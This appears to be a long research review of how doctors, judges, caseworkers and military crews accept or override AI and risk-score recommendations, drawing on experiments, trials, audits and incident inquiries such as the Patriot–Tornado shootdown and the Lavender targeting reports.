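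Professionals at their usual work may behave differently from online volunteers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed in 71% of cases and the second in 65%.

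This difference came almost entirely from findings that were not urgent. For critical findings, which need immediate treatment, the figures were 67% and 65%. The radiologists may have examined X-rays with critical findings more carefully, whether or not the AI had flagged anything.

The radiologists in the AI-second group hardly ever changed an answer once they had recorded it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those the AI contradicted. They were also less inclined than the AI-first group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, compared with 91% for the AI-first group and 90% for the AI-second group. Judging first therefore limited the AI's influence on the radiologists, but most of that influence would have made their answers more accurate.

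### Doctors with a failing AI

Judging first should be most useful when an AI that has worked well begins to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with 48 participants, some of them final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before judging. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

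The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They edited its answers so that its accuracy dropped after every ten recordings. For the last ten, they also paired each recording with a picture of a different one, as a further sign that the system had broken down.

| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
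| 11–20 | 60% | better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 21–30 | 50% | better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58%, worse than unaided |

The AI-second group's first answers are the unaided baseline. The accuracy of these answers did not change significantly over the experiment, so the participants could still do the task. They did worse than the AI when it was good, and when it was bad they did worse than they would have done alone.

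In the last ten recordings, every answer from the AI was wrong, so the participants' accuracy was also their correct-override rate. The AI-first group got 65% right and the AI-second group 52%, where random guessing would have got 50%. This was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The AI-second group's first answers were more accurate than its final ones, because participants changed too many right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer.

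Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gap, calculated from the reported spread, runs from about −2 to 27 points. The result therefore does not establish that judging first makes doctors worse, but a large benefit from judging first looks unlikely in these conditions.

Most participants did not realise that the AI was failing. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. By then the AI had been wrong 20 times out of 40, including ten times in a row.

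When the AI contradicted them more often, participants could conclude that either it or they were getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that they blamed themselves. In the AI-second group, participants' confidence in their first answers had fallen significantly by the third set of recordings, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth set. The claim that the AI was 96% accurate may have led them to doubt their own hearing first.

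The researchers call this account tentative, and the ratings support it only weakly. Over the whole experiment, trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and confidence in the final answers fell about as much, from 3.39 to 3.04. People's stated trust may also be a poor guide to their behavior. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective in them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was.

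The behaviour is an example of strong automation bias because the participants had heard the evidence themselves. Requiring doctors to listen to a heart and record an answer prevents the weak form, but they may still abandon their answer when the AI contradicts it.

Several features of this experiment limit how far its results can be generalised. More than a third of the participants were final-year students and fewer than a quarter were experienced physicians, although experience did not affect the results. All participants saw the four levels of AI reliability in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed, but the accuracy of their first answers stayed steady, which suggests that fatigue was not the main cause. In the last ten recordings, participants may have been reacting to the mismatched pictures as well as to the AI's errors, which makes those results harder to interpret. A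 real malfunction would probably be subtler than an AI that is always wrong, and doctors would have other information about the patient.

The veterinary radiologists had the opposite problem and almost never changed a recorded answer. They were specialists with a median of nine years' experience, doing a task from their daily work. The people listening to heart sounds rated their own skill at this as 3 out of 5 on average. Confidence may therefore matter more than the order of work in how people use an AI's second opinion.

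### When the AI is usually right

A larger trial compared judging before and after seeing the AI's answer, using an AI that performed well throughout. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors had to propose diagnoses, give evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis and recommend next steps. They used a customised version of GPT-4, an older language model, which compared their reasoning with its own and listed points of disagreement.

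| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI-second | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's median score was 89.5%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 90%. The AI's average score is a fairer comparison with the doctors' scores, which are also averages. Neither group of doctors did significantly better or worse than the AI alone.

The three-point gap between AI-first and AI-second could easily be chance, since the trial had only enough cases to detect a gap of about ten points. But AI-first doctors scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the decisions that would affect a patient most, the final diagnosis and the next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable.

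AI-first doctors spent an average of 631 seconds on each case and AI-second doctors 688, a difference that was not significant. After the researchers excluded six AI-second doctors who had not followed the instructions, that group's average rose to 723 seconds and the difference became significant. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in time, so judging first probably adds only a modest amount of time, at least in experiments.

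The trial also found that the AI did not reliably analyse cases independently of the doctors' answers. In the AI-second arrangement, doctors pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was instructed to do its own analysis before considering them. The researchers checked 29 cases from each arrangement. When the AI had received the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not, its list included all three of the diagnoses doctors had proposed for that case in only 3%.

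The AI's answer partly repeated the doctors' own, although they thought they were getting a second opinion. This may have put the AI-second group at a disadvantage unrelated to when the doctors saw the AI's answer. The check covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers devised it after the trial. Still, the remedy is simple, because software can withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

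After seeing the AI's answer, AI-second doctors improved their actionable decisions in 52 cases (about 36%) and made them worse in 12 (about 8%). They worked from written summaries that already contained the relevant facts, so the trial did not test whether they would have asked a real patient the right questions.

### Reasons and lists of options

Designers can display reasons alongside the AI's answer instead of changing the order of work, hoping that doctors will spot faulty reasoning. The people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment who followed 64% of the wrong suggestions were shown explanations.

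Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. A panel of specialists had scored each drug 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. The clinicians averaged 0.357 without AI advice. Correct recommendations raised the average to 0.384, which was not a significant difference, and incorrect ones lowered it to 0.299.

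Each recommendation came with either no explanation, prescribing rules, a list of the four features of the patient's history that had contributed most, or an uninformative statement that it was based on diagnostic codes. Clinicians did worst when they saw a wrong recommendation with the list of features, averaging 0.262. That was significantly below their score without advice, but not clearly below the 0.298 they averaged when a wrong recommendation had no explanation. The list therefore did not protect them from wrong advice, and it is unclear whether it did additional harm.

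In this experiment, clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar with it at all. Greater familiarity went with more confidence and lower accuracy, so overriding the recommendation was not a sign of good judgement.

Results were more encouraging in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), in which 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Some worked alone, while others received a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who received the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two forms of help produced no significant improvement.

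The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's errors, but their figures leave room for doubt. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% with the diagnosis alone. The model was also right in 80% of cases when it produced step-by-step reasoning, compared with 75%. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the reasoning. But the reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, so at least part of the benefit probably came from the model's better diagnoses.

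Lists did worst in that experiment. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time. A list may make the first diagnosis look as if it has already been judged better than the others, even though one might expect a list to encourage comparison.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) also found that offering more options did not help. The researchers asked 228 intensive care physicians how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose difficult cases in which the AI often gave poor advice.

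| What the physicians saw | Best treatment chosen | If they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice, but physicians who saw one recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment close to it, such as a slightly different dose, and these adjusted treatments were much more likely to be among the best. A few said the recommendation made them think harder about the patient.

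Doctors can adjust an AI's recommendation only when the decision is a matter of degree. In the heart-sound experiment, participants had to classify each sound as normal or abnormal, so they could only accept or reject the AI's answer. When doctors can adjust a treatment, seeing a mediocre recommendation first may do less harm, because they can improve on it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, found that explanations sometimes helped clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. It also found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI, particularly when its explanations were very reassuring. A fluent explanation can be just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

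### When the order of work matters

Judging first generally makes people agree with the AI less, so its value depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. Among the veterinary radiologists, on findings that experts can usually agree about, the group that judged before seeing the AI's answer caught 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 62% for the group that saw the answer first. But it also rejected 6% of the AI's right answers, compared with 4%. If we put these rates into the error formula, judging first reduces total errors only when the AI is wrong more than roughly a third of the time.

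That threshold is imprecise because the differences between the groups were small, and it treats all errors as equally serious. If missing one of the AI's errors did ten times as much harm as adding a new one, judging first would be worthwhile once the AI was wrong about 5% of the time. A hospital might therefore require judging first for possible cancers but not for minor findings.

Some doctors need encouragement to accept correct advice from AI. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) concerns Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct suggestion from the AI and made a wrong diagnosis. Their final answers were right in about 74% of cases, while the AI was right in about 85%, judging from the paper's figures. Asking examiners to commit more firmly to a diagnosis before seeing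 the AI's answer would probably not have helped.

The order matters most when doctors would otherwise accept the AI's answer without examining the evidence, and when they are skilled and confident enough to keep a right answer that the AI contradicts. It matters less for urgent findings that they would examine carefully anyway. Judging first also does little for doctors who doubt their own ability, because they may abandon their first answer when the AI disagrees. For them, Berger and colleagues' method of asking a second person to break the tie looks more promising than asking the same doctor to reconsider.

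Even if judging first does not make doctors more accurate, patients may prefer it, and it may help doctors keep their skills. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), people were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, but not if the doctor had reached an independent judgement beforehand. On skills, Sánchez describes a Polish study in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, and nobody has shown that judging first would prevent it.

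Recording doctors' first answers also lets a hospital detect a failing AI that individual doctors overlook. Suppose doctors judge 70% of heart sounds correctly without help, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their first answers would disagree with it in 34% of cases. If the AI began to get every case wrong, they would disagree in 70%. Each doctor might blame the extra disagreements on a bad day, but someone comparing first answers across the whole department would see that the disagreement rate had roughly doubled.

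## Risk scores for judges, social workers, police and job centres: who overrides and why

A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial has to predict what that person will do, unlike a doctor working on an old case with a settled diagnosis. To help with such predictions, courts, police forces and welfare agencies give their officials risk scores calculated from the records of earlier cases. The official normally makes the final decision, so this is review before effect. How often officials override the tools varies widely. Judges in Virginia rejected more than half of one tool's recommendations, while in about 95% of cases police in Spain kept the risk level their software had assigned.

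### A court that withheld the score from half its cases

After police arrest somebody in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official decides at a first hearing how that person can go free until trial. The official, whom most of the research calls a judge, can accept a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or demand a cash deposit (bail). *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial of a risk score at these hearings, the first in a real court.

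The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses the person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turns these results into a recommendation for either a signature bond or bail.

Court staff calculated the scores for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and ties to the area. The researchers analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year and checked whether each person missed a court date or committed a new crime.

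Every case had a score, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) could count how often the judge's decisions matched recommendations the judge had never seen.

| | Judge not shown the PSA | Judge shown the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge demanded bail when the PSA recommended bail | 43% | 52% |
| Judge demanded bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |

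Showing judges the PSA raised agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, to 75.5%. Most of that agreement would have happened anyway, so the 75.5% does not mean that the PSA was guiding three quarters of the decisions. A recent review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, mistakenly gives 70% as the agreement rate for judges who saw the PSA, when it is the rate for those who did not.

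It is harder to tell whether the PSA improved the decisions. The court never learns whether someone given bail would have stayed out of trouble without it, just as a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Randomisation gets around this problem because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If a larger share of one group gets signature bonds and stays out of trouble, the judge must be demanding bail unnecessarily from a smaller share of that group. Researchers can therefore estimate how much the PSA changed the error rate without knowing the error rate in either group.

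In Imai and colleagues' published data, 22.4% of cases without the PSA ended in a signature bond followed by a new crime, and 52.4% ended in a signature bond followed by no new crime. With the PSA, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. Together, these differences give an estimated reduction in errors of slightly under two percentage points, but the margin of error, calculated from the same figures, is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and a more refined method, also found no significant change in errors. They did not find that seeing the PSA helped the judge pick the right recommendations to override.

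The judge's overrides of the PSA seem to have done more good than harm, at least if demanding bail unnecessarily counts the same as failing to demand it when needed. By the researchers' estimates, following the PSA every time would have led to bail for more people who did not need it. This is partly because the PSA was stricter, recommending bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, demanded bail in 25%.

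*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, covers all 30 months and reaches a similar conclusion. It reports modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. The PSA also made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

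Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court dates missed them only slightly more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail may have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If so, even perfect advice could have changed little, because the judge would have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power over most people's behaviour.

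### Judges with aims the score leaves out

In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences. It recommended "diversion" for those with low scores, meaning probation or a similar alternative to jail, or a shorter jail term for people who would otherwise go to prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score, but that there was no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment.

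Stevenson and Doleac found in a 2019 working paper that people who scored just low enough for a diversion recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be jailed than people who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases. One Virginia judge explained ignoring the score by saying, "I also don't go to psychics". Judges also followed the recommendation less over time, from 45–50% of cases in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. If experience with the tool had increased automation bias, we would expect the opposite. The novelty may have worn off after the first training sessions, or judges may have decided that the score did not help.

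Judges departed from the score partly because they cared about things it was not designed to measure. Young people reoffend more often, so being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more previous spells in jail or prison added nine. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Judges were six to seven percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score and sentence under the state's guidelines.

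In a simulation where judges always followed the risk score, the chance of going to jail or prison rose by 15 percentage points for defendants under 23 relative to older defendants, compared with an actual rise of four points. Judges could accept that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think prison was wrong, so overriding the score was not necessarily a mistake.

Other departures are harder to justify. Among defendants without a diversion recommendation, judges were about three percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white ones with similar scores and guideline sentences. Racial gaps in sentencing also grew after the score's introduction in the courts where it had the most influence. Black defendants tended to have higher scores there, and judges were harsher on them than on white defendants with the same score.

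### Whether overrides improve the decision

Overrides are easier to judge when the law gives the official a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city. Judges there are supposed to release most defendants while keeping down missed court dates and new arrests, and they may consider nothing else. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

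A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If the judge's 80 commit more misconduct than the algorithm's 80 would have, her overrides have made the decisions less accurate.

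Some of the people the algorithm would have released stayed in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The researchers estimated this from the cases of lenient judges, who release many people whom strict judges would detain. The estimate relies on cases reaching judges more or less at random.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Nearly 70% of all the judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

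The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants with similar data, which is another reason not to judge reviewers by their override rates. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. The judges' printed reports included details of the charges, where the defendant lived and notes from a pretrial officer. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does not predict misconduct very well. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money.

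In Dane County, by contrast, the judge did better than the tool, but the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations as they stood, including how strict they were. A tool can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still make more errors because its threshold is too low. The mid-Atlantic tool also predicted misconduct well, and the judges there usually decided from the report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had less chance to learn something new about the defendant.

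### A fault at a child-protection hotline

A programming fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study what officials do when a score is miscalculated, which neither court study shows. Hotline staff there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen labelled the case "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

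The fault entered zeros for some facts about families' histories, so some of the scores on screen were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and looked at what staff had done.

Besides the score, staff knew what the caller had told them and could look up the family's history with child protection, the courts and other public services. Those records still held the correct facts even when the score used wrong ones. Staff had also learned to read them before the score existed. The score came without any explanation, so staff had no clue that its inputs were wrong, but they also had no convenient summary to discourage them from opening the records.

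Staff investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The 66% includes the mistakes, so staff followed correct labels more often than wrong ones by somewhat over nine percentage points. In the notation used earlier, their correct-override rate *d* for these labels was 0.43 and their false-override rate *f* was about a third. These rates imply a sensitivity of only about 0.25, compared with 1.8 for the weaker loan officer in the illustrative example. The comparison is a little unfair to the hotline staff, because a label could be wrong by a single point on the scale and because staff were also supposed to consider matters outside the score.

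Staff did much better when the fault made a family look safer than it was. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the score for removal from home was more than 12 points too low. Staff had apparently noticed real problems, because among investigated calls in the 11 to 15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated scores but for only 15% of the others.

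When the fault made a family look more dangerous than it was, staff corrected for it only among the highest scores. The rules may partly explain this imbalance, because staff could order an investigation of a low-scoring family on their own but needed a supervisor's agreement to drop a mandatory one. They may also have feared missing an abused child more than ordering a needless visit. The study cannot separate these explanations.

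Staff did take the tool into account. They investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label before the tool was introduced, and 71% of those that qualified afterwards. They still investigated about 45% of all calls, but the share of investigations that ended without any services for the family fell from 63% to 56%. The errors were not part of a randomised experiment, and other changes could have contributed to the results. Still, this is some of the best evidence that people can benefit from a score and catch many of its mistakes during ordinary work.

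### Where officials almost never override

VioGén, the Spanish police system, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. An officer fills in a checklist, and a formula weights the answers to produce one of five risk levels, from "not appreciable" to "extreme". According to Spain's Ministry of Equality, each level has its own set of police measures, so an officer who accepts the level also largely decides what protection the woman gets.

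Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the external audit that the EDPS cited, gives the 95% figure and notes that VioGén is designed only to make recommendations. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) traces it to a 2014 study, so the figure predates the new protocol in Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) and may not describe what officers do now.

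Eticas Foundation and AlgorithmWatch both say that officers can raise VioGén's risk level. If officers could not also lower it, the 95% of cases left unchanged include every case in which an officer thought the level was too high. Officers can also influence the level without overriding it, through their answers to the checklist. Stevenson and Doleac looked for similar manipulation in Virginia by checking whether scores bunched just below the cut-off, and found no clear sign of it. The same check on VioGén would show whether some officers adjust their answers instead of overriding the level.

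Poland's job centres had an even lower override rate. From 2014 they used a computer-guided interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could receive. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that staff changed the assigned profile in 0.58% of cases. Staff had many clients and little time for each. Their training barely prepared them to question a profile, and managers discouraged changes.

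Such a low rate would be ideal only if more than 99% of the profiles were right, which seems unlikely for a short interview that sorts people into three groups. The pretrial tools in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. But low accuracy alone does not prove that the Polish staff were too deferential. They could correct only the mistakes they noticed, and a few minutes with a client may give them no evidence that the profile is wrong.

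Paperwork can also encourage officials to agree with a tool. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases officials should pursue. According to 2024 press reports based on documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, officials have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. The explanations could help the Home Office find faults in the tool, but requiring them only for rejections makes accepting quicker and leaves no record of whether an official who accepted had looked at the case.

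### Information, authority and the cost of differing

The cases differ in what officials knew beyond the score, whether they were allowed to depart from it, and what consequences they faced if they did.

| Setting | Decisions that matched the recommendation | Information the score left out | Authority to differ | Cost of differing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, diversion from jail or prison | 44% | Circumstances of the case, reasons for mercy | Full | No written reasons needed |
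| Allegheny County, "mandatory" label | 66% | The call, correct family records | Supervisor must approve closing the case | Seeking approval |
| Dane County, bail | 75.5% | Police account, lawyers' information | Full | No formal cost |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | 82% | Charge details, officer's notes | Full | No formal cost |
| Spain, VioGén | About 95% | Officer's own knowledge of the case | Can raise the level | Not measured |
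| Poland, job centres | More than 99% | What the client said in person | Yes, on paper | Time, managers' disapproval |

Extra information gives officials a reason to override, but does not ensure that they override well. The mid-Atlantic judges all received the same kind of report, and most made worse decisions by acting on the parts that the algorithm did not use. The hotline staff had an advantage because they could check the facts that the score had got wrong. An employer who wants useful overrides should therefore give staff the records behind a score and train them to recognise which additional facts are predictive.

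Staff may have more authority to change a decision in one direction than in the other. Allegheny County let its staff be more cautious than the score without asking anyone, but they needed permission to be less cautious. This rule makes sense if missing an abused child is much worse than visiting a safe family. However, it makes review better at correcting scores that are too low than scores that are too high, so some families receive needless visits.

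How often officials override risk scores may depend a good deal on the personal consequences of doing so. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built a mathematical model in which a recommendation acts as a default, so departing from it carries a penalty even for someone with good reason to disagree. For example, a judge who releases a defendant labelled high-risk may expect more blame if that person commits a crime than they would without the label.

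Following a recommendation can also protect an official from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. This fits the idea that judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision.

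Virginia officials designed a separate risk score for sex offenders only to lengthen the recommended sentences of high-risk offenders. After its introduction, sentences for people convicted of rape became about 24% shorter on average. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they faced worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffended than for locking up someone who would not have, so a low score may have helped them justify a shorter sentence.

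Virginia's rules for non-violent offenders also made it easy to ignore the score. Judges had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the state's guidelines. A low risk score added diversion to the sentences the guidelines allowed, but the usual jail or prison term was still allowed, so a judge could reject the recommendation for diversion without giving written reasons. This is almost the reverse of the reported rule for IPIC, and it probably helps explain why judges rejected more than half of the recommendations.

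Job security probably also matters. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence from courts does not suggest that judges rely too heavily on algorithms. But that is no reassurance about job centres, because judges are used to making independent decisions and defending them, whereas a job-centre employee who changes a profile may have to justify it to the manager who sets their workload. The six cases involve different tasks and tools, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes. But the two with the highest agreement, in Spain and Poland, do not show that people in general defer to algorithms.

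### Deference or a good tool

The 95% agreement in Spain could reflect deference, a good tool or both, since people may defer to a tool that deserves it.

To find out how much the recommendation influences officers, Spain would need to know what they would decide without it. If officers who had not seen the level chose the same one 92% of the time, showing it would account for only about three points of the 95% agreement. If they did so 60% of the time, it would account for 35 points. These figures are hypothetical, but Dane County obtained actual figures by withholding its printout from half the cases.

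Withholding a risk level may be unacceptable when a woman's safety depends on it. The police could instead use AI-second review, in which officers record their own assessment before seeing the system's. Every woman would still benefit from both assessments. Comparing officers' first and final assessments would show how often they disagreed with the system, and how often they then deferred to it.

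Even a strong influence on officers would not prove that they defer too much, because the system may have corrected their mistakes. To find out whether they do, the police would have to compare outcomes in cases where officers changed their first assessment with outcomes in cases where they kept it. Repeat violence is an imperfect measure, because good protection may prevent it and make a correct high rating look like a false alarm. The police would therefore have to compare women who received similar protection.

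Testing staff with planted cases, like the fictitious threats in airport X-rays, would also help. Allegheny County learned how its staff responded to wrong scores only because of an accident. An agency could get similar evidence safely by giving staff closed cases, some with altered scores, and recording which files they opened before deciding. Those records would help the agency judge whether staff who accepted a wrong score had missed the evidence or had seen it and deferred to the score.

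## Decisions in seconds: missile defence, target lists and timed experiments

The bail judges in the last section had time to read a report before deciding. A missile crew may have about a minute to accept or reject a computer's classification. Nobody can reverse the decision once the missile hits, so only review before then can help the people in danger.

### One minute to identify a missile

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

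The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, their radar displayed a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming directly towards them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

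The computer classified objects partly by how they flew. Its criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery's crew also lacked information that might have corrected the computer's error. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the pilot and navigator did not know they needed to follow the procedure for flying without it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably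 have helped the battery's crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

The Patriot crew's main problem was a lack of evidence against the computer's classification. The US Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, which sounds like training in automation bias, but the one independent check within this crew's reach, the IFF query, seemed to confirm the classification. Waiting would probably have produced contrary evidence, because the Tornado's flight path was changing and the board believed the system would then have reclassified it.

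### Twenty seconds for each name

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published Abraham's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation of a system that marked people in Gaza as potential bombing targets. The investigation relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said the system, also called Lavender, rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on characteristics they shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people, though the number depended on where officers set the threshold, which they sometimes lowered when they ran short of targets.

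About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% had the Hamas affiliation Lavender had assigned them. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and checked only that the person was a man, for instance by listening to a voice. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman's voice meant that Lavender was wrong. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate assessment of expected civilian deaths followed his check.

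According to B., the most common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man. Checking for a male voice could not catch that error, so the correct-override rate *d* for wrongly marked men was zero and would have stayed zero however long B. listened. If the 10% error rate from the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not Hamas operatives, and the check could have saved only the women among them.

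The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The military denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It says its directives require analysts to examine every target independently and assess the likely civilian harm of each strike.

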